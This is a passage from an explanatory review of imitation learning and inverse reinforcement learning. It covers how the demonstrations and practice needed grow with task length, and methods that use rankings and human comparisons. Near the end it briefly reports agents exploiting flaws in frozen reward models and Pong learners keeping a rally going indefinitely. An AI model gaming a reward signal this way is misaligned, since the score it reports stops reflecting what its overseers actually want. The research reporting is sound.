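| 1 | 100 | 3 | 16 |
| 1 | 500 | 571 | −6 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 6,241 | −32 |
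| 4 | 1,000 | 2,885 | 6 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 2,225 | −16 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,397 | 7 |

For scale, a Hopper expert that Li and colleagues used in 2025 scored about 3,600 in a run.

Over 100 steps, cloning did at least as well as TV-AIL. Cloning's loss rose by a factor of 4.5 between 500 and 1,000 steps, slightly more than the factor of 4 it would rise by if it grew with the square of the length, and by a factor of 2.5 between 1,000 and 2,000. Compounding error should produce this slowdown, because a robot that has already fallen over can't do any worse. The loss per step also grew, from 0.03 points in the shortest task to 3.1 in the longest, although the longest demonstration contained 20 times as many steps to learn from.

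TV-AIL's loss stayed close to zero throughout, so one demonstration can be enough for a 2,000-step task. But this result can't show how the number of demonstrations needed grows with task length, because one was already enough at 100 steps and a learner can't use fewer than one. Measuring that growth would require a task in which one demonstration is too few even for a short run.

Hopper is also an easy case for adversarial methods. Gleave and Toyer pointed out that a fixed positive reward for every step is enough to make this robot hop fairly well. TV-AIL did much better than that, but part of its score may come from the way runs end rather than from the demonstration.

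### What made one demonstration enough

In 2019, Ghasemipour and colleagues suggested that adversarial methods succeed because they match how often the expert visits each state. Xu and colleagues objected that this doesn't identify the tasks where such matching leads to good behaviour. They also said that practical choices influence the robot results, such as how the neural networks are designed and how engineers prepare the simulator's data.

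Their simulation with 19 good states, where one wrong action ends all further reward, removes those influences. TV-AIL loses less than one point there. A neural network can't be the reason, because the learner stores its policy in a table with a separate entry for each state and step. The way TV-AIL measures the mismatch isn't the reason either, because several other adversarial methods did about as well. The remaining explanation is the structure of the task, in which later steps reveal every mistake.

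Adding demonstrations hardly helped cloning in this task. Over 1,000 steps, it lost 998.9 points with one demonstration and 997.6 with ten. Both losses follow from the chance of a mistake at each step. One demonstration shows the right action in one of the 19 good states at each step. In the other 18, the learner guesses between two actions, so its chance of a mistake is ½ × 18/19, or 47%, and it gets through about 1.1 steps on average before its first mistake. With ten demonstrations, the chance is ½ × (18/19)^10, or 29%, and the average is about 2.4 steps.

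By the same calculation, cloning would need about 114 demonstrations to finish 90% of 100-step runs without a mistake, 157 for 1,000 steps and 199 for 10,000 steps. Each tenfold increase in length adds only about 43 demonstrations, because every extra demonstration cuts the chance of a mistake by another 5%. The number of demonstrations needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of task length, even though the loss from a single demonstration grows in proportion to length. The worst-case growth with H² comes from tasks with states so rare that n demonstrations often miss them, whereas all the good states here are equally common.

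### Longer tasks for behaviour cloning

In 2024, Foster and colleagues tested cloning on four tasks whose length they could change. They recorded n runs of H steps each from an expert neural network, then trained a new network of the same design to predict the expert's actions. The shared design meant the new network could in principle reproduce the expert exactly, as their theorem requires. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total was 1 at every length.

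Foster and colleagues lengthened two of the tasks from 50 to 500 steps: Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. Both tasks repeat the same kind of decision however long they last. With the same number of demonstrations, the loss was about the same at every length in Walker2d and fell slightly with length in BeamRider. Foster and colleagues suspect that the improvement comes from the extra data in longer demonstrations. A hundred demonstrations contain 5,000 state–action pairs at 50 steps and 50,000 at 500 steps.

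In the other two tasks, the loss grew with length. It rose slightly in a driving game where a car moves forward one row at each step and changes lanes to avoid obstacles. The car can see only a limited distance ahead, and it earns a point for reaching the goal.

The other was a language task, in which a small language model received the beginning of a string of three kinds of brackets and had to close them all in the right order. It scored one point if the whole string was valid. The loss clearly grew with the number of symbols the model had to write. The paper's introduction describes performance on this task as largely independent of length, but its results section reports the increase.

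Foster and colleagues attribute the increase to more complicated expert policies. An expert that closes 50 brackets has more to keep track of than one that closes 10. As a rough measure of complexity, they multiplied the sizes of the weight tables in the expert's network. The logarithm of this product rose a good deal with length in the bracket task and much less in the driving game, which is consistent with the losses. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately, for example by making the expert more complicated while keeping the task length fixed.

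The theorem is consistent with both the Walker2d result and the seemingly contradictory failure of cloning on Hopper, where even the loss per step rose steeply with length. It limits the share of the total reward that the learner loses to a constant times log|Π|/n. When n is 1 and the policy is a neural network, that limit is far above 100%, so it rules nothing out. Because the limit doesn't contain H, the loss can't grow with length once there are enough demonstrations, but one demonstration of hopping is far too few for cloning.

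Training can also fail for reasons other than a shortage of data. When Foster and colleagues trained the BeamRider network to minimise squared error instead of logarithmic loss, it didn't improve even with 500 demonstrations. They suspect numerical problems during training.

### The same demonstrations with different methods

In their 2025 experiments, Li and colleagues kept the number of demonstrations at 64 and compared cloning with three adversarial methods: Ho and Ermon's, OPT-AIL and their own MB-AIL. The table gives each learner's score as a percentage of the expert's, averaged over three repetitions.

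| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 79% | 58% | 6% |
| Ho and Ermon's method | 89% | 81% | 27% |
| OPT-AIL | 95% | 91% | 34% |
| MB-AIL | 96% | 90% | 99% |

On the humanoid, three of the four methods did badly with 64 demonstrations, but MB-AIL reached 99%. The demonstrations therefore contained enough information, which the other methods couldn't use. Without MB-AIL in the comparison, 64 would have looked like far too few. A method's failure with n demonstrations is thus weak evidence of how many the task needs, though a success proves that n is enough for at least one method.

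Ho and Ermon's humanoid surpassed its expert after 80 demonstrations, so the 27% for the same method is surprising. But the experts had different average scores, about 9,600 and 5,900, and the training also differed, so it is hard to know how much of the gap comes from the demonstrations.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a learner gets more from a demonstration when the reward is simpler. On a 9-by-9 grid with runs of 20 steps, the learner had a single demonstration and practised with a table of rewards. It did about as well as cloning when each of the 81 squares had its own reward, but much better, approaching the best possible score, when neighbouring squares had to share a reward. This agrees with their theory, in which the number of demonstrations needed depends on how many rewards the learner has to choose between.

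They also conclude from Walker2d that the reward is simpler than the policy, but the evidence there is weaker. Halving the width of the reward network from 256 units to 128 barely changed MB-AIL's score, while reducing the width of the policy network from 1,024 units to 256 cut the score from about 4,170 points to 705. But their cloning learner also used a policy network 256 units wide and scored about 2,700, so a network of that size can represent a much better policy than the one MB-AIL found with it. Some of the drop must therefore come from difficulties in training rather than the complexity of the policy.

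### Robot tasks with several stages

Experiments on robots that handle objects, rather than walk, have mainly tested cloning. *Learning Skills from Action-Free Videos* (Fang, Hung and colleagues, 2025) compared 10 and 30 demonstrations on four tasks from LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated robot-arm tasks that each have more than one goal. It tested ordinary behaviour cloning and a diffusion policy, which is a kind of cloning that starts with random numbers and gradually turns them into a sequence of actions. The table shows how often each method completed the tasks.

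| Task | Cloning, 10 | Cloning, 30 | Diffusion, 10 | Diffusion, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put soup and sauce in a basket | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it | 9% | 23% | 6% | 44% |
| Put two mugs in their places | 0% | 3% | 0% | 9% |
| Put a mug and a pudding in their places | 2% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Average | 3% | 7% | 1% | 15% |

Tripling the number of demonstrations raised both averages, but the stove task accounts for more than two thirds of the diffusion policy's improvement. Without that task, the average after 30 demonstrations is about 6% for the diffusion policy and 2% for cloning. Both averages would probably also be lower if Fang and colleagues hadn't left out six tasks on which most of the methods they compared failed.

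They also tested ten simulated single-goal tasks, again with 10 demonstrations per task. Ordinary cloning succeeded in 23% of attempts on average and the diffusion policy in 18%, compared with 3% and 1% on the longer tasks. This gap may be an effect of length, but success rates differed even more among the single-goal tasks themselves. The diffusion policy turned on a stove in 94% of attempts but never opened the top drawer.

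One of the longer tasks also involves turning on the stove. If the diffusion policy did this equally reliably there, its 6% success rate after 10 demonstrations means it placed the moka pot only about 6% of the time. The task would then be hard because of placing the pot, rather than because it has two stages. This inference is rough, since Fang and colleagues trained the learners on the two sets of tasks separately.

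Results on real robots are no more encouraging. In *Beyond Policy Patches*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used two robot arms and a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained it further to predict human operators' actions, which is again behaviour cloning. They varied the number of human demonstrations on two tasks and gave the robot 30 attempts at each setting.

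In the first task, the robot picks up one part with each arm and, while holding both, fits the peg on one into the socket on the other. The robot failed in all 30 attempts after 50 demonstrations, and again after 100, 200 and 300. In the second task, one arm picks up a bowl and passes it to the other arm, which puts it in a drying basket, and the robot then repeats this with a second bowl. The robot succeeded in 20% of attempts after 100 demonstrations, 26.7% after 150 and 30% after 300.

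The table-clearing test is too small to show that tripling the demonstrations helped, let alone that the gains were diminishing, as Jiang and colleagues say. The three percentages stand for 6, 8 and 9 successes out of 30. Six successes are compatible with a true rate between about 8% and 39%, and nine with a rate between about 15% and 49%. The peg results are clearer, although 30 failures in a row would still be unsurprising if the true success rate were 5%.

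These numbers all come from cloning, which uses neither a reward nor practice, so they don't measure how well IRL works. On Hopper, given the same single recording, cloning scored more than 2,500 points below the expert, while an adversarial learner scored only about 30 below. IRL might do much better than cloning at inserting pegs, or it might fail to infer a useful reward from camera images, and we can't tell which from the cloning experiments.

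### Length or precision?

A successful peg insertion takes only about 240 steps, although engineers call it a long-horizon task. The Hopper runs for which one demonstration was enough were four times as long. The longest Walker2d runs were twice as long, and cloning did as well on them as on short ones. So the number of steps alone can't explain why 300 demonstrations weren't enough for peg insertion. The task also requires picking up two objects, coordinating two arms and aligning the parts to within millimetres.

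Jiang and colleagues' other results help to separate these causes, because cloning was unreliable even on short tasks. In one, the robot starts with a peg already in its gripper and only has to insert it into a fixed opening. After 50 demonstrations, it succeeded in 33% of attempts. In another, it has to pick up a stick and put it on a plate, and it succeeded in 30%.

In another experiment, a small specialist controller, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for success, took over from the cloned policy only during the phases that require the most precision. This combination succeeded in all 30 attempts at each of six tasks, including the peg task on which the cloned policy alone had never succeeded. So the cloned policy could already complete the other stages, and its failures came from a few precise movements.

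This evidence isn't conclusive, because the specialists learned to start from wherever the cloned policy left the arms. They may have learned to correct small errors from earlier stages as well as to perform the precise movement.

Some details suggest that a step's position in the task matters. In the table-clearing task, Jiang and colleagues classify picking up and passing the second bowl as critical, but not doing the same with the first. They also classify placing the second of two toys in a drawer as critical, but not placing the first. Errors from earlier stages may have accumulated by the time the robot reaches the second object, but the scene has also changed. The second toy, for example, has to go into a drawer that already contains the first.

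The quality of the demonstrations is another possible cause. Jiang and colleagues note that human operators may be least consistent where the task requires the most precision. After learning from 100 human demonstrations, their model had a 0% success rate on the peg task. Adding another 200 human demonstrations did not raise the rate, but training the 100-demonstration model on ten runs in which a specialist performed the insertion raised it to 60%. The model also learned the specialist's jerky movements from those runs.

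To isolate the effect of length, an experiment has to add steps to a task without making any step harder, and test each length with several numbers of demonstrations. Foster and colleagues did this for cloning with Walker2d and BeamRider. Among the IRL experiments described here, Xu and colleagues' Hopper test comes closest. They used four lengths and four numbers of demonstrations but changed only one of the two at a time, so they tested seven of the sixteen combinations. The task repeats one movement, so the results can't show what happens when a longer task has more stages.

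## How much practice in the environment does the method need?

Adversarial learners can copy a 1,000-step walk from one demonstration, but they need a lot of practice in the environment to make up for having so few demonstrations. Ho and Ermon's humanoid practised for 75 million steps.

IRL takes so much practice because each time the learner revises its guess at the reward, it has to find a policy that does well under the new guess. If it doesn't know the transition rule, finding that policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so IRL has to solve a series of them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that this is odd, because copying an expert should be easier than learning a task from a reward alone.

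### A tree with a million ends

Suppose each run consists of 20 choices between left and right, and every sequence of choices ends in a different place. There are then 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible endpoints. The learner's current guess at the reward function rewards only one of them, and the learner doesn't know which choices lead there. Each practice run tests one endpoint, so a blind search takes about 524,000 runs on average. With 40 choices, there are about 1.1 trillion endpoints.

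Swamy and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, standard IRL algorithms need a number of interactions proportional to |A|^H even to get within half of the highest possible total, where |A| is the number of actions.

The demonstrations show which states the expert visited, but these algorithms don't use that information while they practise. Suppose the reward is at the state where the expert's run ended. In a simulator, the learner can start in the state the expert visited one step before the end and try both choices. It can then start two steps before the end, try both choices again, and finish with the last choice it has already learned. Working backwards this way takes two runs per step, so a task with 20 choices takes 40 runs and one with 40 choices takes 80.

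If the guess puts an even larger reward in some distant part of the tree, this learner will miss it. But it only has to do as well as the expert under each guess, and doesn't need the best possible policy. Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove this in a general form. Averaged over all rounds,

loss under the true reward ≤ shortfall from the expert under the guessed rewards + regret of the guesses

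The regret compares the guesses with the single reward that would have best separated the expert from the learner in hindsight. Standard methods of choosing guesses drive the regret towards zero. The true reward is one of the candidates, so it can't separate the expert from the learner by more than that single reward does.

Ren and colleagues describe a tree in which every guess at the reward scores some other leaf above the one the expert reaches. A learner that has to find the highest-scoring leaf must search the tree again whenever the guess changes, while one that only has to match the expert can stay on the expert's path.

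### Starting where the expert has been

Swamy and colleagues' backward method works like the tree search. For each step of the task, starting with the last, the learner begins in a state the expert visited at that step, takes a random action, and follows the policies it has already chosen for the later steps. For a single step, the number of interactions is at most of order

H³|A|²/ε² · log(|Π||ℛ|/δ)

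where ε is the error allowed at that step, and Π and ℛ are again the sets of candidate policies and rewards. There are H steps, so the total grows with H⁴ for a given ε.

That is an exponential improvement on blind search, but the finished policy can still lose up to εH² points. To limit the loss to a fixed number of points as the task gets longer, ε must shrink in proportion to 1/H², so the bound on practice grows as H⁸. If the loss can be a fixed share of the total points, the bound grows as H⁶. Doubling the task length therefore multiplies the bound by 256 in the first case and 64 in the second. In blind search, going from 20 binary choices to 40 multiplies the number of possible endings by about a million.

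The H² comes from compounding errors, because the learner has practised only from states the expert visited. Behaviour cloning has the same worst case, but practice can still help. Swamy and colleagues give an example with three rows, in which the learner earns a point for each step it spends in the top or middle row. The expert always stays in the middle. Suppose the task has 100 steps, and at the second step the learner's policy wrongly moves down 10% of the time. A cloned policy copies the expert by going straight at the first step, so 10% of its runs spend the remaining 99 steps in the bottom row, and it loses 9.9 points on average. A learner that practises finds that it can move up first, so the later mistake only takes it back to the middle row and loses no points.

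To limit compounding error, Swamy and colleagues also tried FILTER, which starts some practice runs in expert states and the rest at the normal starting point. They gave each learner 25 demonstrations in five simulated tasks. In four of them, FILTER found good policies significantly faster than a strong standard method. Starting half the runs from expert states worked best for walking robots, but starting all of them from expert states was better in the mazes, where the main difficulty is finding the way.

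Ren and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the 2023 paper, report that its best maze scores also relied on mixing expert data into the learner's practice, which the 2023 paper doesn't mention. When they tested FILTER on a large maze without this mixing, it scored zero.

### Practising without resets

Most simulators can start a run in any state, but a real robot can't start in some states, such as the middle of a somersault. In the courier's errand, someone would have to put the key in the courier's hand and carry the courier to the door before each run.

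Ren and colleagues offer two ways around this. In the first, HyPE, every run begins at the normal starting point, but the learner estimates the value of each action from a mixture of its own steps and the expert's. The expert's steps show it where the current guess gives high rewards, so it wastes less time elsewhere. The bound on the loss has a term proportional to H²/√M, where M is the number of policy updates in each round. To keep this term at a fixed share of the total reward, M must grow in proportion to H². The bound relies on strong assumptions about the environment and the learner's value estimates.

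The other algorithm, HyPER, builds a model of the environment from the expert's steps and the learner's own. The learner can start from any state the expert visited inside this model, so it does most of its searching there and uses the real environment mainly to check the result. The model also stays useful when the guess at the reward changes. But errors in the model add to the loss, again with a factor of H².

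Every learner in the experiments in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* received 64 demonstrations of simulated robots moving about. Cloning can match the expert with that many, so the researchers made the tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. HyPE and HyPER approached the expert's score faster than the other methods, and their lead was larger on harder tasks. HyPER practised for 150,000 steps, and the other methods that practised did so for a million.

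In the large maze, where a four-legged robot has to find a goal, all the earlier methods that practise scored zero. HyPE scored higher but still below cloning, and beat cloning only when it could also start from expert states. HyPER beat cloning without starting from expert states in the real environment, and it reached cloning's score with about a tenth of the practice that HyPE needed when starting from those states.

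*Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) describes a simpler way to use the demonstrations, which is to add the expert's steps to the learner's store of past experience. In tests reported in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this helped learners reach 90% of the expert's score considerably sooner on all four simulated robots.

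### When the learner can't do what the expert does

A humanoid robot that learns basketball from a person may not be able to jump as high as that person. If it starts its practice near the rim, it may perfect a dunk from a position it can never reach, when it should be learning a layup. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, study learners like this, for which no candidate policy matches the expert's. Such a learner can't avoid some mistakes, and it needs practice to find out which ones are serious.

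Work by Zeyu Jia and colleagues leads to a negative result. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions each, and the learner has about a million candidate policies, none of them the expert's. In the worst case, finding a nearly optimal policy takes a number of queries proportional to the number of candidates. This holds even if the learner knows the true reward, can start a simulator in any state, and can ask how much any action would be worth to the expert. Therefore, without further assumptions, no IRL algorithm can guarantee good performance with an amount of practice that grows only polynomially with the length of the task.

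The obstacle here is computation, not a shortage of demonstrations. If the learner knows the transition rule, it can choose the candidate that visits states and takes actions most nearly as often as the expert. The number of expert samples this takes depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is about 14 for a million. But Espinosa-Dice and colleagues' method compares every pair of candidates, and about a million candidates make about 550 billion pairs.

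The paper then gives a condition, *reward-agnostic policy completeness*, that makes efficient learning possible. For any candidate policy and reward, each state the expert visits has an action that would improve most on that policy. The condition compares the average of these best improvements with the average improvement that a single candidate policy can achieve across the same states. The largest gap, over all candidate policies and rewards, is the completeness error, ε_Π.

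For example, suppose the expert visits two junctions equally often, and they look identical through the learner's camera. Turning left gains 0.2 points at the first junction and nothing at the second, where turning right gains 0.2. A learner that could distinguish the junctions would gain 0.2 points on average. This learner has to make the same turn at both, so it gains 0.1 on average, and the gap is 0.1.

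With unlimited demonstrations and practice that starts in expert states, the learner's loss is at most

Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(log|ℛ|/m)

Here m is the number of times the learner revises the reward, and ε is the error left in its search for a policy. More practice can reduce ε to 1/H or less, and more revisions shrink the last term. Neither removes the first term, but it grows only in proportion to H as long as ε_Π doesn't grow with the length of the task.

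With dense reward, the bound is useful only when ε_Π is well below 1. With ε_Π = 0.1, the permanent loss is at most 10% of the total at any length. But in tasks where one mistake loses all later reward, the gap itself can grow with H, which makes the loss order H² again. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also acknowledge that their condition doesn't capture whether any policy can recover from a mistake.

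They suggest starting some practice runs in states from imperfect recordings, such as earlier attempts by the same robot. These recordings help the learner practise but don't replace expert demonstrations, because it still infers the reward from the expert alone. The paper's bound improves only if the recordings visit the expert's states often enough. Suppose there are 10,000 candidate policies, 10,000 candidate rewards and a 5% chance of failure. With one expert demonstration of 60 steps and 100 imperfect ones, the imperfect runs must visit each of the expert's states at least 59% as often as the expert does. With 100 expert demonstrations, the figure rises to 98%.

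In one experiment, a barrier blocked the expert's route through a maze, so the learner had to find another. The learner solved the maze when it started from states on a route it could follow, while the other methods that practise in the environment failed. A similar approach sped up learning for robots whose limbs differed from the expert's. But the extra data in these tests came from the best policy the learner was capable of, and an engineer who had that policy would not need IRL.

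Practice can also help when the learner's network is too small to represent the expert's policy. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that the learner can then succeed if it can represent the value of each action to the expert. The learner has to ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches, whereas in IRL the expert only supplies recordings. The bound on the number of questions grows with H⁵ when the total reward of a run has a fixed cap.

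### How practice grows with length

The comparison by Li and colleagues also includes bounds on the number of practice runs. The table shows what these bounds imply for a task ten times as long, with the total reward again capped at 1 and everything else in the formulas unchanged. OGAIL is an adversarial method for environments whose transition rule is a weighted mixture of known ones.

| Method | Practice runs grow with | Demonstrations, 10 times the length | Practice runs, 10 times the length |
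|---|---|---|---|
| MB-TAIL | H | × 3.2 | × 10 |
| OGAIL | H² | × 10 | × 100 |
| OPT-AIL | H² | × 1 | × 100 |
| MB-AIL | No growth | × 1 | × 1 |

With OPT-AIL, the longer task needs no more demonstrations but 100 times as many practice runs. Each run also has ten times as many steps, so the learner takes 1,000 times as many steps in total. Even with MB-AIL, the learner takes ten times as many steps in total.

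MB-AIL learns the transition rule, which keeps the number of runs from growing. It keeps every candidate rule that fits its practice data nearly as well as the best one, and plans with the one that predicts the highest reward. If that prediction is too high, the next run provides evidence against the rule. The bound on the number of runs is of order σ²d_E·log|𝒫|/ε², where 𝒫 is the set of candidate rules, σ² is the largest variance of the total reward under any policy the learner might use, and d_E measures how many different situations the learner may have to test before it can predict the rest.

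This doesn't contradict the exponential result for the tree. If the learner knows nothing about how the tree branches, it may have to test a large part of the roughly two million states, so d_E is enormous. The formula contains no H, but d_E can still grow with the length of the task. The bound also doesn't count computation, and searching all policies and transition rules in every round could require a lot.

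Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the amount of practice needed. Its main term contains the factor e^(−n), where n is the number of demonstrations, so ten demonstrations make that term about 22,000 times smaller. Another term shrinks more slowly, but the theorem supports practice most strongly when demonstrations are very scarce.

In experiments with 64 demonstrations, MB-AIL reached its best performance after about 60,000 practice steps on Hopper, 120,000 on Walker2d and 90,000 on the humanoid. OPT-AIL took about 210,000, 320,000 and 220,000 steps on the same tasks. The humanoid figures aren't directly comparable, because OPT-AIL levelled off at about a third of the expert's score while MB-AIL nearly matched it.

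### Forty minutes on a real robot

According to Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, earlier IRL methods could need thousands of practice runs, which made them impractical for real robots. Their method, MPAIL2, learned to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere in under 40 minutes, including time to reset the scene and update the networks. It had no prior training or simulator, and was given recordings of what happened in the demonstrations but not the expert's actions.

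MPAIL2 learns a model that predicts the results of its actions and uses it to compare possible plans before it moves. The table shows success rates on three tasks, averaged over three training runs with 50 trials each. "Best" is the most successful version saved during training and "final" is the version at the end.

| Task | MPAIL2, best | MPAIL2, final | MPAIL2 without planning, best | Cloning |
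|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 100% | 62% | 64% | 94% |
| Pick and place | 82% | 68% | 16% | 12% |
| Put a mug on a plate | 55% | 35% | 4% | 34% |

Cloning used the same number of demonstrations, along with the expert's actions. A reinforcement learning method with the same amount of practice never succeeded, although it had demonstrations with actions and, where possible, a detailed hand-written reward. An IRL method that neither planned nor learned a model also failed every time, so the model seems to have made such short training possible.

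The final version did no better than cloning on the mug task and much worse on block pushing, so someone has to test the saved versions on the robot to find the best one. The reported training times don't include those tests.

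## What can replace further demonstrations?

A learner can find out through practice where its own actions lead, but not what the expert wants. If the demonstrations leave that unclear, the learner needs more information from people. Another demonstration of the same task may add little, because the expert takes much the same route each time. Engineers can get more from each demonstration by choosing the environment, combining demonstrations from imperfect demonstrators, or dividing the task into stages. They can also collect other kinds of information, such as rankings of poor demonstrations, people's opinions of the learner's attempts, demonstrations of related tasks, or reports of success and failure.

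### Ranking imperfect runs

With most IRL methods, the learner performs about as well as the courier in the recordings. Ranking the recorded runs can help it do better. If the higher-ranked runs all cross fewer wet squares, then wet squares probably lower the reward, and the learner can avoid them more thoroughly than the courier did in even the best run.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, turned this idea into a method called T-REX. A neural network gives every state a reward, and adding these up gives a total R for each run. The probability that run A is better than run B is then

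P(A better than B) = exp(R_A) / ( exp(R_A) + exp(R_B) )

If the better run totals 3 points and the worse run 2, the probability of the correct order is 20.1/(20.1 + 7.4), or 73%. This is the maximum entropy formula with only two runs to choose from. Training adjusts the network to make the known ranking as probable as possible. Each pair adds to the loss the negative logarithm of this probability, here 0.31. If the network had reversed the totals, the pair would add 1.31.

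Even one ranked pair is evidence against a reward of zero everywhere, because that reward gives either ordering of the pair a probability of 50%. Demonstrations alone could not provide such evidence, however many there were. T-REX also finds the reward without planning or practice, and then solves one reinforcement learning problem instead of a series.

For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues took 12 runs from a partly trained program and ranked them by score. Twelve runs make 66 pairs, but the results of many comparisons follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, so the whole ranking contains only about as much information as 29 yes-or-no answers. To get more training examples, they sampled thousands of pairs of short clips from the runs, assuming that a clip from a better run is usually better too.

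In seven of the eight games, the learner beat the best of the 12 runs. In Breakout, for example, the best run scored 32 and the learner averaged 221. In the eighth game, Hero, the best run scored 13,235 and the learner scored nothing. It also scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the recordings came from human novices and the best recording scored 2,600. Brown and colleagues point out that both games involve navigating a maze and balancing several objectives. They are therefore more like the courier's errand than Breakout is, so T-REX did worst on the tasks where a substitute for demonstrations would help most.

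These rankings were unusually reliable because they came from exact scores. When workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged the same runs instead, their majority judgments matched the true order for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. With these judgments, the learner still beat the best run in five of eight games. In Enduro, a racing game where the workers did little better than chance, the learner's average score fell from 587 to almost zero.

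Sometimes nobody has to rank the recordings. In tests with simulated robots, Brown and colleagues assumed that later attempts by a learning program were better than earlier ones. On Hopper, the best attempt in the weakest set of recordings travelled 3.7 units of distance. The learner travelled 15.1 units when trained on the true ranking and 10.7 when trained on the time order.

### Making the ranking with noise

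*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) describes another way to avoid human ranking. Its method, D-REX, clones a policy from a few recordings, runs the clone with more and more random actions mixed in, and ranks the runs by the amount of noise. T-REX then learns a reward from this ranking. For example, if a courier steps in more puddles on noisier runs, puddles are probably bad. If the courier looks out of the window equally often on all runs, the view probably doesn't matter.

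D-REX generated 100 ranked runs from one recording for each simulated robot or ten for each Atari game. The final learner beat the best recording in eight of nine tasks. On the simulated robot HalfCheetah, the score rose from 188 to 973. Adding more noise takes computer time and practice but no human time, so it is a real saving when a simulator is available. D-REX didn't always make the best use of a recording, however. On Hopper it averaged 2,072 points, while Ho and Ermon's adversarial method averaged 2,700.

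The same paper gives a condition under which a learner is certain to outperform its demonstrator. As in Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, a reward that is wrong by up to 0.01 in each state can make the learner lose 2 points over an effective horizon of 100 steps. The demonstrator must fall short of the best possible total by more than this loss plus an allowance for planning errors. If each step is worth up to 1 point, the threshold is 2% of the maximum at any length, so length alone doesn't make it harder to beat a demonstrator who misses a fixed share of the points.

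The paper also proves that seven comparisons are enough to remove 99% of the possible reward weights if each comparison cuts them in a random direction. Brown and colleagues say that collecting such comparisons is infeasible in practice. A rough substitute is to use noise to produce a wide variety of runs, but noise can only vary what the clone already does. If the cloned courier never reaches the door, none of the 100 runs shows an open door, so the ranking gives no evidence that opening it is worthwhile. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) raises the related objection that more noise may not always mean worse behaviour in complex tasks.

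### Comparing clips of the learner's own runs

If a courier never steps onto a ledge, the learner can't tell whether the ledge is dangerous or the courier just dislikes it. A learner that practises may eventually step onto the ledge and fall into the canal. If a person then compares a clip of the fall with a clip of a walk without one, the learner finds out how bad falling is without the courier having to fall in.

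*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such comparisons without any demonstrations. Throughout training, the learner practises with its current estimate of the reward while a person compares pairs of clips from its runs, and the learner updates its estimate with the same formula that T-REX later used. The method assumes a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious.

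Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and people usually took three to five seconds to compare a pair. With 700 comparisons per task, learners nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were more mixed. People spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task. Christiano and colleagues also used 900 comparisons to teach Hopper, a one-legged robot, to do backflips in less than an hour, although a backflip is much easier to recognise than to demonstrate with such a robot.

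The person has to keep comparing clips throughout training, because early clips show only what an untrained learner does. In Pong, learners trained on early comparisons alone sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

Judging a two-second clip takes as long for a short task as for a long one. But a clip rarely shows whether an action will help later, which matters more in long tasks. In the corridor example, one possible reward gives a point at the door and the other gives 1/H for each step forward. Demonstrations can't distinguish these rewards, but a comparison could if one clip shows a courier walking forward and the other shows a courier standing still, both far from the door. Someone who cares only about the delivery should call the clips equal. But most people would surely choose the walking courier because walking looks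 like progress, and the learner would infer a reward for walking.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) saw something similar in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their human judge preferred clips in which the learner seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. These preferences were meant to encourage exploration, but they trapped the learner in repetitive, useless behaviour.

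### Comparisons and demonstrations together

Comparisons also depend on the learner doing something worth comparing. If it only moves at random near the start, every clip shows failure. Ibarz and colleagues found that comparisons alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games where points are rare.

They therefore gave the learner three to nine expert runs of each game as well. The learner first imitated these runs and then improved using comparisons. In most experiments, a program made the comparisons using the game's score. About 1,000 comparisons were enough for the learner to beat pure imitation in seven of nine games, and adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

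In Q*bert, a learner given five expert runs and 1,133 comparisons did better than one given 6,800 comparisons and no expert runs. Ibarz and colleagues assume that a person makes 750 comparisons an hour. At that rate, the 6,800 comparisons would take about nine hours. The 1,133 comparisons would take an hour and a half, and the five expert runs took about 84 minutes to record, for a total of just under three hours.

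Most of the benefit came from the first demonstrations. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single run, made a clear difference, and half of them gave about the same scores as the full set. After that, adding comparisons helped more than adding recordings.

Even together, they didn't solve the long games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the expert averaged about 33,000 points and the learner reached 3,000. A similar learner trained on the game's true score reached only 4,640, so most of the gap came from the difficulty of learning to play, even with the right reward.

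Ibarz and colleagues also took reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new learners on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new learners exploited flaws in the reward models, and their real scores collapsed while the predicted rewards kept rising. A person who is still comparing clips during training can see such behavior and mark it down. A reward model trained this way is therefore hard to reuse without collecting more comparisons.

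### One new video after 117 others

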